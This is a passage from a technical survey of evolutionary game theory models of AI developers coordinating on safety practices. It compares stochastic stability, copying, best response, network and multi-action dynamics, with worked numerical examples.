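Two Unsafe developers can be in the same group with one Safe partner, where each Unsafe developer earns u₁. If u₁ exceeds the payoff in an all-Safe group, a single such group can start a move to Unsafe in a population of any size. This cannot happen with two players, because an Unsafe developer then earns less than the all-Safe payoff whichever action its partner takes.

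For example, let Safe earn 0, 1 or 4 with zero, one or two Safe partners, and let Unsafe earn 2 when its partners act alike and 5 when they differ. Everyone earns 4 in an all-Safe industry and 2 in an all-Unsafe one, but two mistakes can move the industry from all-Safe to all-Unsafe. The reverse move takes three mistakes, enough to form an all-Safe group, because two Safe developers earn only 1 each even if they meet. All-Unsafe is therefore stochastically stable. If Safe earns 3 instead of 1 with one Safe partner, two mistakes are enough in either direction, and both outcomes are stochastically stable. This payoff pattern would be unusual for a safety practice, since skipping the practice would have to earn the most when exactly one partner also skips it.

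The stag hunt meets the first condition for every h below 1, because all-Safe yields a payoff of 1 and Unsafe never yields more than h. So all-Safe is stochastically stable in a large enough population even at h = 0.9, where Safe fails every test for risk dominance and has a basin of only 5%.

How large the population must be depends on h. It always takes three mistakes to leave all-Unsafe, because a Safe developer earns nothing without two Safe partners. To leave all-Safe, suppose m developers become Unsafe and land in separate groups. They spoil the project for 2m Safe developers, while the other N − 3m still earn 1. Safe's average payoff falls below h only if

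m > N(1 − h)/(3 − h).

With h = 1/2, m must exceed N/5. In a population of six or nine, two mistakes are enough to leave all-Safe, so all-Unsafe is selected. In a population of 12, it takes three mistakes to move in either direction, so both outcomes are stochastically stable. In populations of 15 or more, all-Safe is selected. With h = 0.9, all-Safe is selected alone only if there are at least 63 developers.

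Kamiński and colleagues prove that this kind of reversal can occur at an arbitrarily large population size. In the example where Safe earns 0, 1 or 4, suppose Unsafe earns 3.9 instead of 5 when one partner is Safe and the other Unsafe. Then s₂ is above u₁, so all-Safe is stochastically stable in a large enough population. But with 39 developers, all-Unsafe remains stochastically stable. Two Unsafe developers in the same group each earn 3.9, while the average Safe developer earns about 3.89, because one Safe developer has two Unsafe partners and earns 0. As u₁ approaches s₂, the population needed for all-Safe to be stochastically stable grows without limit.

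Payoff levels also matter when developers copy from a single matching, in a way they do not under best response. In the earlier stag hunt with a bonus of 1 for every developer with two Unsafe rivals, all-Unsafe gives higher payoffs than all-Safe, although the tipping point is unchanged. Developers who copy the action with the highest payoff in the population respond to this difference, so large populations select all-Unsafe.

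### The order of limits

Robson and Vega-Redondo's result relies on developers making mistakes so rarely that even very unlikely matchings can matter. Among 99 developers, the chance that three particular Safe developers land in the same group is one in 4,753. They then need more favorable matchings in later rounds, while Safe is still rare. The chance of getting all these matchings shrinks rapidly as the population grows, but for a fixed population it does not depend on the mistake probability ε. If ε is small enough, favorable matchings after three mistakes are therefore more likely than a fourth mistake.

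A large population with a fixed mistake rate behaves differently. *Long-run behavior of games with many players* recounts Jacek Miękisz's proof of this for the two-player model when one player revises at a time. If the mistake rate is small enough, a sufficiently large population spends almost all its time in states where all but a small share of players use the risk-dominant action. Random matching no longer helps the payoff-dominant action, because each action's average payoff is almost always close to its expected value given the population shares.

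For three-developer games, the same reasoning leads to the basin test. Away from the tipping point, developers nearly always identify the better action, then choose it with probability 1 − ε. Each state in which Safe is the better action multiplies the odds of all-Safe by about (1 − ε)/ε, and each state in which it is the worse one divides them by the same amount. The outcome on the side of the tipping point with more states is therefore favored. Kamiński and colleagues do not prove this for three players, but they expect the model to behave as it does when players meet infinitely many times per period, the case Kim studied.

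The predicted outcome of the stag hunt with h = 1/2 can therefore change twice as the population grows. If mistakes are extremely rare, all-Unsafe wins with nine developers and all-Safe wins with 15. If the mistake rate then stays fixed while the population keeps growing, all-Unsafe eventually wins again, because its basin covers 71% of the starting shares. At that larger population size, all-Safe wins again if the mistake rate falls far enough.

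Which order of limits is right for an industry of a given size depends on whether companies depart from their usual practice more or less often than chance makes the worse action look better. Such misleading comparisons are very rare in a large industry, so almost any realistic mistake rate exceeds their frequency, but in a small industry they can occur every few rounds. Kamiński and colleagues likewise recommend estimating the relevant parameters before choosing which limit to take.

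Stochastic stability also describes only what Binmore and Samuelson (1994), in *Muddling Through*, call the "ultralong run", in which random shocks move the population repeatedly between equilibria. They distinguish this from the long run, in which the population reaches an equilibrium determined by its starting point. If population size is taken to infinity before time is, the replicator equation applies and the starting point decides the outcome permanently.

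### How long the wait is

Even in a small industry, the ultralong run can take a very long time to arrive. With ten developers in the example where a = 4.5, the industry needs five simultaneous mistakes to leave all-Safe and six to leave all-Unsafe. If each developer makes a mistake in 5% of periods, all-Safe lasts about 16,000 periods on average and all-Unsafe more than 350,000. If a period is a month, all-Safe would last about 1,300 years. With 100 developers and a 1% mistake rate, it would last around 10^67 periods.

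The wait is also extremely sensitive to the mistake rate. Binmore and Samuelson draw on Glenn Ellison's analysis of Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model with 100 players, in which the risk-dominant action becomes the best reply once 33 opponents use it. In that case, halving the mistake rate multiplies the time the population takes to approach its long-run frequencies by 2^33, or more than eight billion.

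Binmore and Samuelson argue that noisy copying removes the need for so many simultaneous mistakes. In their model, a player occasionally compares its recent payoff, which includes a random shock, with a fixed aspiration level. If the payoff falls short, the player abandons its action and copies a randomly chosen member of the population. There is a small chance of miscopying, called mutation, and a single mutation can bring back an unused action and end a unanimous state. After that, payoff shocks sometimes cause players to abandon the better action, so the population can cross the tipping point without further mutations.

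The reported expected wait for 100 players is about 1.7 × 10^72 periods in Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model and about 3 × 10^5 periods with noisy copying. Both figures assume that the mutation rate is one in a thousand and that 33 players must change before the risk-dominant action becomes the best reply. If each player reconsiders about once a month, the shorter wait is still 25,000 years.

Noisy copying also changes which equilibrium wins. Write q_S(x) and q_U(x) for the probabilities that a Safe and an Unsafe player, respectively, abandon their action when a share x of the population is Safe. In a large population, Binmore and Samuelson's condition selects Safe if

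the average of ln q_U(x) − ln q_S(x), over x from 0 to 1, is positive.

The derivation of the condition is for two-player games, but it uses only the chance of abandoning each action in each state, so the condition also applies to larger groups. If the abandonment probability is proportional to exp(−β × payoff), the condition becomes the average-gain test. Other relationships between payoffs and abandonment can give different answers.

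In one example, Safe players never abandon their action in an all-Safe population and abandon it 75% of the time when almost everyone else is Unsafe. Unsafe players abandon theirs 25% of the time in an almost all-Safe population and 50% of the time in an all-Unsafe one. Averaged over all possible shares of Safe players, both probabilities are 37.5%, and neither action is risk-dominant. But the odds of all-Safe against all-Unsafe grow with the number of players, N, as (4/3)^N, which is about three trillion to one with 100 players. Safe has the advantage because its players rarely abandon it when it is common, which makes the first steps away from all-Safe especially unlikely.

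Binmore and Samuelson use an image from Drew Fudenberg and Christopher Harris to explain how their model differs from Kandori, Mailath and Rob's. Simultaneous mistakes let a population jump over a basin, so only the basin's width matters. A population that changes one player at a time has to "swim upstream", so the strength of the current matters too. In a game with two strict equilibria, Binmore and Samuelson's model, unlike Robson and Vega-Redondo's, selects the same outcome whether the population grows first or the mutation rate falls first.

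### Fixed players who remember past play

A population of interchangeable developers roughly approximates an industry with a few well-known companies. In Peyton Young's model of adaptive play (1993), the same n players meet in every period. Each looks at a sample of M recent periods and chooses its best response to what the others did, except when it makes a rare mistake. With more than two players, it matters who makes the mistakes and whether they happen in the same period.

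Maruta and Okada study unanimity games in this setting. In such a game, each developer gets p if all choose Safe, q if all choose Unsafe, and nothing if the group splits. One developer can disrupt all-Safe with M mistakes, by choosing Unsafe in M consecutive periods. The others then see no period in which either action would have given them anything, so both actions are best responses and they may switch.

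A second route is for n − 1 developers to choose Unsafe in the same periods. The remaining developer switches once such periods make up a share p/(p + q) of its sample, which takes (n − 1)Mp/(p + q) mistakes. This is fewer than M only if q is more than n − 2 times p. The same calculation applies in the other direction, so if neither payoff is more than n − 2 times the other, it takes M mistakes to leave either equilibrium, and both are stochastically stable. With four developers, this covers payoffs that differ by up to a factor of two, and with ten, by up to a factor of eight. With three developers, it covers only equal payoffs.

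Kim's single-population model always selects the higher-paying equilibrium of these games. Maruta and Okada attribute the disagreement with adaptive play to the mistakes each model can represent. When developers are drawn from one population, a mistaken player can appear in any role, so no player can be certain of facing exactly one deviator. In adaptive play, the deviator can be the same company every time. Young later found the same indeterminacy when each role has its own large population. In that model with n players, both equilibria survive if the ratio of their payoffs is at most (n − 2)^(n−1), which is 8 with four players and 81 with five.

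The difference also affects the stag hunt. With ten developers, h = 0.04 and a sample of 20 periods, play leaves all-Unsafe only if all ten developers choose Safe by mistake in the same period. A developer whose sample includes that period expects Safe to earn 1/20, which is more than 0.04, so everyone may switch. Play leaves all-Safe only if at least one developer is Unsafe in each of the 20 sampled periods, because even one successful period makes Safe worth keeping. Leaving all-Safe therefore takes 20 mistakes, compared with ten for leaving all-Unsafe, so all-Safe is stochastically stable.

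In Kim's model, about 70% of the population must switch to Safe by mistake before a developer sees a 0.04 probability that all nine of its partners are Safe, so All-Unsafe is stochastically stable. For large samples and groups of n, counting mistakes in the same way shows that adaptive play selects Safe if h is below 1/(n + 1) and Unsafe if h is above 1/n. These limits are close to the average-gain limit and, in larger groups, far above the basin limit. Simultaneous mistakes are still very rare. If each of ten developers errs independently in 5% of periods, all ten would err together about once in 10^13 periods.

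Small payoffs can also decide the outcome in adaptive play. Suppose four developers play a unanimity game where all-Safe pays 1 and all-Unsafe pays 1.1, but Safe also pays 0.01 to a developer with one or two Safe rivals. One Safe developer in an all-Unsafe group is then enough to make Safe the best response for the others, whereas one Unsafe developer in an all-Safe group does not make Unsafe the best response. By a theorem of Maruta and Okada, all-Safe is the only stochastically stable outcome, however small the extra payoff is. Kim's model still selects all-Unsafe, since w(1/2) is negative. *Multiplicity and Sensitivity of Stochastically Stable Equilibria in Coordination Games* describes this sensitivity to small payoffs as a general feature of adaptive play when the loss from deviating alone is not overwhelmingly larger at one equilibrium than at the other. The outcome can then depend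 notably on payoffs in groups that are almost evenly split.

### Which test decides

The following table gives the deciding test for a coordination game with one tipping point. Unless otherwise noted, the population is large and mistakes are very rare.

| Revision rule | Model of mistakes | Information on payoffs | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response, or copying the better-paid action | Equally likely in every state | Average over all possible groups | Basin test |
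| Log-linear response | Rarer when they cost more | Average over all possible groups | Average-gain test |
| Pairwise comparison | Noisy copying that follows payoff differences, with rare experiments | Average over all possible groups | Average-gain test, with a correction in small populations |
| Abandoning an action that falls short, then copying at random | Shocks to payoffs, with rare mutations | Own average payoff plus a shock | Average log ratio of abandonment probabilities |
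| Copying the better-paid action; mistakes vanish for a given population | Equally likely in every state | One random matching per period | Payoff levels: all-Safe wins if s₂ exceeds both u₀ and u₁ |
| Copying the better-paid action; population grows at a fixed mistake rate | Equally likely in every state | One random matching per period | Basin test, proved for two-player games and expected for three |
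| Best response by the same n players | Equally likely in every state | Payoffs known; others' choices from a sample of past periods | Count of mistakes by particular players; both outcomes can survive |

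## Copying direct rivals: small industries and networks

In a large population, developers can copy members of other groups that succeeded where their own failed. When three leading developers all compete with one another, their group is the whole population (N = n), so each can copy only the rivals whose choices affect its own payoff. Copying can then eliminate a safety practice that passes every test for risk dominance.

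### Copying inside one group

Suppose m of the n developers are Safe. A Safe developer has m − 1 Safe rivals and an Unsafe developer has m, so a developer deciding whether to copy a rival that took the other action compares s_(m−1) with u_m. No developer faces a choice between these two payoffs, because changing its own action does not change how many of its rivals are Safe. With three developers, the comparisons are as follows.

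| Safe developers | Copying compares | An Unsafe developer's best response compares | A Safe developer's best response compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s₀ with u₁ | s₁ with u₁ | s₀ with u₀ |
| 2 | s₁ with u₂ | s₂ with u₂ | s₁ with u₁ |

The payoff from universal adoption, s₂, does not appear in the copying column. However large s₂ is, no one in a mixed group earns it, so players have no example of it to copy.

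The values a, b and c describe what a developer gains or loses by changing its own action, so they do not determine what copying does here. In terms of the gains d_k,

s_(m−1) − u_m = d_(m−1) − (u_m − u_(m−1)).

The first term on the right is what a Safe developer gains by staying Safe. The term in brackets is what an Unsafe developer gains from one more Safe rival. Copying therefore favours Safe only if a Safe developer gains more from staying Safe than an Unsafe rival gains from it. For three developers, d₀ is −c and d₁ is −b, so neither depends on a. If b is positive and Unsafe developers do not lose from their rivals' safety, every mixed group ends up all Unsafe.

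In the three-developer stag hunt with h = 0.2, Safe passes the basin, average-gain and Harsanyi–Selten tests. But when only one or two developers are Safe, each Safe developer earns 0 and each Unsafe one earns 0.2. Copying therefore leads all three to Unsafe, as it would for any positive h.

This can also happen with two developers, even though all the tests give the same result in that case. In the earlier two-developer table, all-Safe is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. But when one developer plays Safe and the other plays Unsafe, the Safe one earns 1 and the Unsafe one earns 5, so copying leads to all-Unsafe.

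Kamiński and colleagues point out that with exactly three hunters, one random mistake is enough to leave all-Stag, but leaving all-Hare takes three, because copying cannot add a stag hunter while anyone is still hunting hare. All-Hare is therefore stochastically stable. Their example uses h = 1/2, but the counts are the same for any h between 0 and 1.

### Best response in the same group

When two of the three developers in the stag hunt are Safe, a best-responding Unsafe developer would switch to Safe, but either Safe developer would switch to Unsafe. The first to revise therefore decides the outcome. If all three are equally likely to revise first, the group ends all-Safe with probability 1/3, compared with zero under copying.

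When mistakes are rare and equally likely in every state, best response also selects all-Unsafe. Developers can leave all-Safe after one mistake, if a Safe developer reacts before the mistaken one returns to Safe, but leaving all-Unsafe takes two mistakes. The rules differ more clearly when mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer. Under the log-linear rule, the long-run odds of all-Safe against all-Unsafe are exp(β(1 − 3h)), so Safe prevails if h is below 1/3. Under pairwise comparison with rare experiments, the odds are exp(−2βh), so Unsafe always prevails.

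With h = 0.2 and β = 10, the odds are about 55 to 1 in favour of all-Safe among best responders, but about 55 to 1 against it among copiers. In a group of copiers, a lone Unsafe developer's strategy spreads to everyone 87% of the time, while a lone Safe developer's does so 1.6% of the time.

### Relative payoffs

If a developer abandons Safe in an all-Safe group with h = 0.2, its payoff falls from 1 to 0.2 and each rival's falls from 1 to 0. The developer is worse off than before, but it now earns more than its rivals, so they have reason to copy it.

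Biologists knew this effect before economists applied it to firms. An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that, once common, resists invasion by a rare alternative. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) extended the concept from infinite populations to finite ones. In a finite population, the stable behaviour is "spiteful": it lowers competitors' payoffs as well as raising the player's own. Schaffer found that spite increases as the population shrinks. Each player in a small population is a large part of its competitors' environment, so harming them noticeably improves its relative position.

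In *The evolution of walrasian behavior*, Vega-Redondo (1996) found a similar effect among firms that choose how much to produce, copy successful rivals and occasionally experiment. In the long run, they all produce the Walrasian quantity, the amount that would maximise profit if a firm took the market price as given.

A small example shows how copying can drive profits to zero. Three firms each pay 1 per unit to produce a good that sells at 13 minus their total output. If each makes 3 units, the price is 4 and each earns 9, and no firm can earn more by changing its output alone. If one firm makes 4 units anyway, the price drops to 3, and that firm earns 8 while the others earn 6. The others then copy the firm that is ahead, the price falls to 1, and everyone earns nothing. A firm that cuts its output back to 3 raises the price to 2 and earns 3, but its rivals earn 4, so nobody copies it.

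*Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2001) extends Vega-Redondo's result to other games in which a player's payoff depends on its own action and a total over all players, such as contests for a prize and the use of a shared resource. These games are submodular in an ordinal sense, which roughly means that doing more becomes less attractive as others do more. The theorem does not apply to the stag hunt, where Safe becomes more attractive as others adopt it, but the same comparison of relative payoffs still drives copiers to all-Unsafe.

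Relative payoffs can also favour Safe, if adopting the practice hurts rivals. Suppose each Safe developer in the stag hunt with h = 0.2 takes customers from the other two, which lowers each rival's payoff by 0.3 whatever that rival does. This leaves a, b and c unchanged. A lone Safe developer now earns 0, while its Unsafe rivals earn −0.1. If two are Safe, they earn −0.3 each and the Unsafe one earns −0.4. Safe is ahead in both cases, so copying ends at all-Safe. If each rival lost 0.5 instead, copying would still end at all-Safe, although everyone would earn 0 there and 0.2 at all-Unsafe.

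Differences between firms complicate the prediction. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010), in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, show that if firms' production costs differ even slightly, every outcome in which the firms act alike occurs some of the time in the long run. In their experiments, however, the Walrasian outcome still predicted behavior well.

A safety practice can be just as sensitive to differences between developers. Suppose one of the three developers in the stag hunt earns an extra 0.5 under either action, perhaps because it has more customers, and everyone copies the highest earner. With h = 0.2, this developer earns at least 0.5 when it is Safe, while an Unsafe rival earns only 0.2. The others therefore copy it when it is Safe, and they also copy it if it becomes Unsafe. One mistake by this developer can move the group in either direction, so everyone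 being Safe and everyone being Unsafe are both stochastically stable.

Fu and Ramazi (2020) study this kind of copying in *Evolutionary Matrix-Game Dynamics Under Imitation in Heterogeneous Populations*, where everyone plays two-player games against everyone else and payoffs differ between players. Their examples include firms that copy the product features of whichever firm had the largest market share last season. They prove that the population always reaches an equilibrium if every member has the payoffs of a coordination game. When the members differ, almost all equilibria in which they make different choices are unstable. Copying a firm with different payoffs can therefore produce a stable industry standard, but that standard may reflect what suits the leader or what the leader happened to be doing.

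### When copying is harmless

Copying does less damage if developers can see a group in which Safe has worked. Suppose there are two separate markets with three developers each, one all-Safe and the other with a single Unsafe developer. The three Safe developers in the first market earn 1 each and the two in the second earn 0, so the average Safe payoff is 0.6. If the Unsafe payoff h is below 0.6, developers that compare average payoffs across both markets will all choose Safe, including the Unsafe one. If they copy the highest earner instead, they will choose Safe for any h below 1.

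The number of other markets also affects which outcome survives rare mistakes. The counts below are for h = 0.2 in the random-matching model of Kamiński and colleagues.

| Population | Mistakes to leave all-Safe | Mistakes to leave all-Unsafe | Stochastically stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | All-Unsafe |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | All-Unsafe |
| 9 | 3 | 3 | Both |
| 12 | 4 | 3 | All-Safe |

All-Safe also prevails in every larger population. So in this game, three other groups are enough to reverse the outcome, provided that developers also copy those outside their own group. If developers in four isolated markets copied only their direct rivals, each market would behave like a separate population of three.

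Remembering past successes can substitute for observing other markets. Suppose the three developers compare the average payoff of each action over the last M periods. If all were Safe until one became Unsafe in the latest period, Safe's average is 3(M − 1)/(3(M − 1) + 2). With M = 2, this is again 3/5, so remembering one successful period has the same effect as seeing one successful market. With a memory of 12 periods and h = 0.2, Safe's average stays above Unsafe's until the lapse has lasted 11 periods, which gives the Unsafe developer time to check the record and return to Safe. Memory cannot help a new practice get started, because there are no past successes to remember.

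If Safe gives its user a private benefit v whenever the joint project fails, copying favours Safe in mixed groups only when v exceeds h. But a lone adopter would then also gain from Safe, so adoption would no longer be a coordination problem.

A benefit that requires one partner can help Safe spread without removing the all-Unsafe equilibrium. Suppose two Safe developers can share a testing tool worth v to each, while a lone adopter still earns nothing and each developer still earns 1 if all three adopt. If v is above h, two Safe developers earn more than the Unsafe one, which then copies them. A lone adopter still earns less than its rivals and switches back to Unsafe. Best responders could do better from that point, because either Unsafe developer would gain by joining the adopter.

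Friedman, Huck and colleagues observe that players who imitate use more of the available information than players who learn from their own payoffs, but do not necessarily do better. In a single group, the extra information is misleading because a rival earned its payoff with different partners from those the copier would have after switching.

### Copying neighbours on a network

Most industries lie somewhere between a single group and a population in which anyone can meet anyone. A network represents this by linking each developer to a limited number of others, its neighbours, which it both plays against and copies. Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, study large regular graphs, in which every player has the same number of neighbours, k. Each player plays a two-player game with every neighbour. The paper compares several ways in which an action can spread:

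- Under death-birth updating, a randomly chosen player abandons its action and copies a neighbour, with a chance proportional to the neighbour's fitness.
- Under imitation updating, the player does the same but can also keep its own action, which competes on equal terms with those of its neighbours.
- Under birth-death updating, a player chosen in proportion to fitness passes its action to a random neighbour. Pairwise comparison, in which a player compares itself with one neighbour, gives the same results in their analysis.

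Because actions spread locally, players who use the same action end up next to each other. If each player has three neighbours and half the population is Safe, each neighbour of a Safe player is Safe with probability 3/4. Ohtsuki and Nowak show that when payoffs only slightly affect copying, the share of each action follows a replicator equation with altered payoffs. The altered payoffs favour an action that does well against itself, an effect they call assortativeness, and an action that does better than the other when the two meet, an effect they call spite.

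The balance between assortativeness and spite depends on the updating rule. Birth-death updating weights them equally, while death-birth updating gives assortativeness k + 1 times the weight of spite. Under imitation updating, the ratio is k + 3 to 3. The rules differ for a reason similar to the one in a single group. In pairwise comparison, a developer competes for influence with a neighbour it has just played, so any benefit it gives that neighbour counts against it. In death-birth updating, the competitors are neighbours of the same vacant site, and in a sparse network they seldom play each other.

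Whether Safe has the larger basin depends on Safe's payoffs with a Safe and an Unsafe neighbour, s₁ and s₀, and Unsafe's payoffs with the same neighbours, u₁ and u₀. *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* (Cassese, 2018) uses an example in which s₀ = 0, u₁ = 1, u₀ = 2 and s₁ varies between 1 and 3. All-Safe is payoff-dominant in this game if s₁ is above 2, but Safe would be risk-dominant only if s₁ were above 3.

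| Updating rule | Safe has the larger basin if | Limit on s₁ in the example | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth-death or pairwise comparison | s₁ + s₀ > u₁ + u₀ | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Imitation | (k + 3)s₁ + (k + 1)s₀ > (k + 1)u₁ + (k + 3)u₀ | (3k + 7)/(k + 3) | 2.67 | 2.85 |
| Death-birth | (k + 1)s₁ + (k − 1)s₀ > (k − 1)u₁ + (k + 1)u₀ | (3k + 1)/(k + 1) | 2.50 | 2.82 |

Death-birth and imitation updating can therefore give the payoff-dominant action the larger basin even when it is not risk-dominant. With s₁ = 2.8 and three neighbours, the tipping point is 0.38 under death-birth updating and 0.45 under imitation, compared with 0.53 in a well-mixed population. Birth-death updating on a network enlarges whichever basin is already larger in a well-mixed population, and in this example it raises the tipping point to 0.58.

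In the two-player stag hunt, Safe has the larger basin under birth-death updating if h is below 1/2. With three neighbours, the threshold rises to 0.6 under imitation and 2/3 under death-birth updating. As the number of neighbours grows, both thresholds fall towards 1/2.

These thresholds apply to large networks with more than two neighbours per player and few short loops. A small industry in which all the developers compete is full of short loops, so clustering gives no advantage and the comparison within a single group applies instead. The thresholds also assume weak selection. *Coordination and equilibrium selection in games* simulates stronger forms of copying and finds that replicator-style copying and best response both select the risk-dominant action, whatever the number of neighbours. When players instead copy their most successful neighbour, the payoff-dominant action can win on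 a sparse network even if it is far from risk-dominant. This advantage shrinks as players gain neighbours and vanishes when everyone is linked to everyone else.

Real developers have different numbers of rivals. Cassese considers networks made of communities, each with its own number of neighbours per player and few links to the others. Numerically, it is enough for s₁ to exceed the average of the communities' separate limits. If half the players have three neighbours and half have ten, this average is about 2.66 under death-birth updating, whereas the second community alone would need 2.82. However, the equation tracks a single share of Safe players for the whole network, so it cannot represent one community settling on Safe while another stays Unsafe. That outcome seems likely if few links connect them.

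### Three-player games between neighbours

The tests disagree in groups of three because of the middle payoff b, which pairwise games lack. *Stochastic stability in spatial three-player games* (Miękisz, 2004) puts three-player games with the same a, b and c on networks, but its players choose best responses instead of copying. On a triangular lattice, each player has six neighbours and plays a three-player game on each of the six triangles it belongs to. Under the log-linear rule, Safe is stochastically stable if a > b + c, so the average-gain test again determines the outcome.

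A tie in that test can break in a large population. Miękisz shows that if a = b + c, both outcomes are equally common on a lattice of fixed size as the noise vanishes. But if the noise is low but fixed and the lattice is large enough, almost everyone plays Unsafe when b is positive and Safe when b is negative. This happens because, at any moment, a few players in a large population will be making mistakes. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 3, a single mistake lowers the potential by 6a = 24 in an all-Safe population and by 6c = 18 in an all-Unsafe one. Isolated mistakes are therefore more common around all-Unsafe, and the many populations that are nearly all Unsafe are together more likely than those that are nearly all Safe.

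The result changes when the players stand in a circle and each plays one game with the neighbours on its left and right. If mistakes are equally likely in every state, the sign of b alone determines the outcome, and Safe is stochastically stable only if b is negative. A developer at the edge of a Safe stretch has one Safe and one Unsafe neighbour, so its choice depends on b. When b is positive, a single Unsafe developer can lead the whole circle to switch to Unsafe. Switching back takes mistakes by about half the players, because an Unsafe developer switches to Safe only when both its neighbours are Safe. In the stag hunt b equals h, so all-Unsafe is selected however small h is. A circle of three is the same as a single group of three, where best responders also need one mistake to leave all-Safe and two to leave all-Unsafe.

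Under the log-linear rule, the size of the circle can matter. If b is positive but small, leaving all-Safe requires one mistake that costs a, after which the retreat continues without further mistakes. Leaving all-Unsafe requires a first mistake that costs c and then N − 2 more that cost b each. Safe is therefore stochastically stable if

a > c + b(N − 2).

With three developers, this condition is the average-gain test, and each additional developer makes it harder to meet. In the example with a = 4.5, b = 1 and c = 3, all-Safe prevails in a circle of three, but all-Unsafe prevails in any larger circle.

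## Three or more strategies

Developers may have more than two actions to choose from, for example if they can adopt either of two competing safety standards or neither. With two actions, copying and best response move a large population in the same direction. With three, the population's state is a point in a triangle, and the two rules can move it in different directions.

Under best response, only the action with the highest payoff gains players, and the others lose players at the same proportional rate. Under the replicator equation, which models copying, every action with an above-average payoff gains players, and the ratio between any two actions' shares changes at a proportional rate equal to their payoff difference. Copying therefore depends on the sizes of the payoff differences, not only on which payoff is highest.

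### Two competing standards

Suppose developers meet in pairs and choose between standard A, standard B and Unsafe. Each standard yields a payoff of 6 if the partner follows the same one and 1 otherwise, while Unsafe always yields 3. Golman and Page (2009) use these payoffs in *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt Games With Multiple Actions* as an example of a stag hunt with more than one way to cooperate. A standard yields more than Unsafe on average when over 40% of developers follow it.

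If 38% of developers start with standard A, 20% with standard B and 42% with Unsafe, the payoffs are 2.9 for A, 2 for B and 3 for Unsafe. Developers who best-respond choose Unsafe whenever they reconsider, so both standards disappear. If developers copy one another instead, A grows because its payoff is above the average of 2.76. A reaches 40% when B has fallen to about 15%, and from then on A has the highest payoff and takes over.

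All-Unsafe attracts 32% of the starting states under best response and about 27% under the replicator equation, which models copying. Golman and Page prove that in such games All-Unsafe always attracts a smaller share under copying. Copying leads to a given cooperative outcome from every starting state where best response does, and from some others.

More standards can still make cooperation harder. With the same payoffs, all-Unsafe attracts 61% of starting states under best response with five standards and 94% with ten, because adopters are split among too many options. Golman and Page show that all-Unsafe's share approaches 100% under both rules as the number of standards grows, if Unsafe's payoff is more than three times a lone cooperator's.

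### Rules that almost never agree

In many three-action games, the two rules disagree about only a small fraction of starting states. Golman and Page construct a family of games in which the rules disagree about almost all starting states. The entries are payoffs to the action on the left, and N here is a parameter that makes the payoffs more extreme, not the population size.

| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 |
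|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1 | −N | −1/N |
| Action 2 | 2 − N³ | 2 | 2 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All-1 and all-2 are both strict equilibria. All-3 is not an equilibrium, because action 2 earns 2 against action 3.

With N = 5 and a third of the population starting on each action, action 1 earns −1.4, action 2 earns −39.7 and action 3 earns 0. Best responders therefore switch to action 3, and after about three rounds of revision actions 1 and 2 are each down to 1.6%. Action 2's payoff was negative only because of its losses against action 1. Now that action 1 is rare, action 2's payoff rises above zero, it becomes the best response, and the whole population ends up playing it.

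From the same starting point, copying leads to everyone choosing action 1. Action 2's heavy losses pull the average payoff down to −13.7, so actions 1 and 3 both gain players while action 2 quickly loses them. By the time action 2's share has fallen to about 7%, action 1 has about 46% of players and the highest payoff.

Golman and Page's proof shows that copying and best response disagree more widely as N grows. If N is above 2, copying leads to all-1 whenever action 1 starts with a share above 1/N. Best response leads to all-2 whenever actions 1 and 2 both start above 1/N. The rules therefore disagree on at least (1 − 2/N)² of the triangle, which is 36% for N = 5, 81% for N = 20 and 96% for N = 100.

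Action 3 makes this possible by attracting best responders at first and then losing them. Golman and Page give general conditions under which the same thing happens. Measure all payoffs relative to action 3, and set action 1's payoff against itself to 1. As the games become more extreme, the following conditions are sufficient:

- Action 2 earns more than action 3 against action 3, so action 3 cannot last.
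- Action 1 earns no more than action 3 against action 3, but the difference shrinks to zero.
- Action 1's loss against action 2 grows without limit.
- Action 2's loss against action 1 grows faster still, and also outgrows action 2's gains against itself and action 3.

The two growing losses make action 3 the best response at almost every starting point. But action 2 loses so much more than action 1 that action 1 still earns more than the average, so it spreads by copying. Golman and Page concede that these games are unlikely to arise in practice.

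Golman and Page also looked for features that any such family must have. They originally claimed in Theorem 2 that if the overlap between the two rules' basins vanishes, every strict equilibrium action must be a best response at almost no starting points. They then published a correction limiting the theorem to uniformly evolutionarily stable equilibria, where the equilibrium action earns more than the population average throughout a neighbourhood of the equilibrium that does not shrink as the payoffs become more extreme. Theorem 4 needed the same correction. It covers broader classes of rules, in which actions with above-average payoffs become more common or players abandon actions whose payoffs rank too low. The construction above remains valid.

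*Learning by replicator and best-response* (Castro, 2016) gives an example that shows why the restriction matters. When everyone plays action 1, it earns only 1/n more than action 3. If nobody plays action 2, copying leads away from all-1 once just over 1/(3n + 2) of players choose action 3. As n grows, the basin of all-1 under the replicator equation shrinks to zero. Yet action 1 remains the best response in about 48% of the triangle, and best responders who start there all end up playing it. The overlap between the two rules' basins therefore vanishes even though a strict equilibrium action is often the initial best response. The uncorrected theorem would have ruled out this combination.

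### Cooperation with predators

In the previous family, best response reaches the payoff-dominant outcome and copying does not. Golman and Page get the opposite result by adding two actions to the stag hunt. A naive player tries to cooperate in a way that others can exploit, and a predator exploits naive players. When their parameter N is 10, the payoffs are:

| | Against hare | Against stag | Against predator | Against naive |
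|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hare | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stag | 1 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Predator | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Naive | 0 | 0 | −100 | 0 |

Suppose a quarter of the population starts with each action. Predators earn 25, stag hunters 3.5, hare hunters 2 and naive players −25, so best responders become predators. After about 2.5 rounds, 94% of the population are predators and 2% are naive, which reduces a predator's payoff to 2. Stag hunters are also down to 2% and earn 1.2. Hare hunting becomes the best response, and everyone ends up hunting hare.

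Copying leads to stag hunting instead. Predators gain exactly what naive players lose, so predation does not change the average payoff of 1.375. Stag hunters earn more than that, and their share grows from the start. It keeps growing whenever it starts above 10%.

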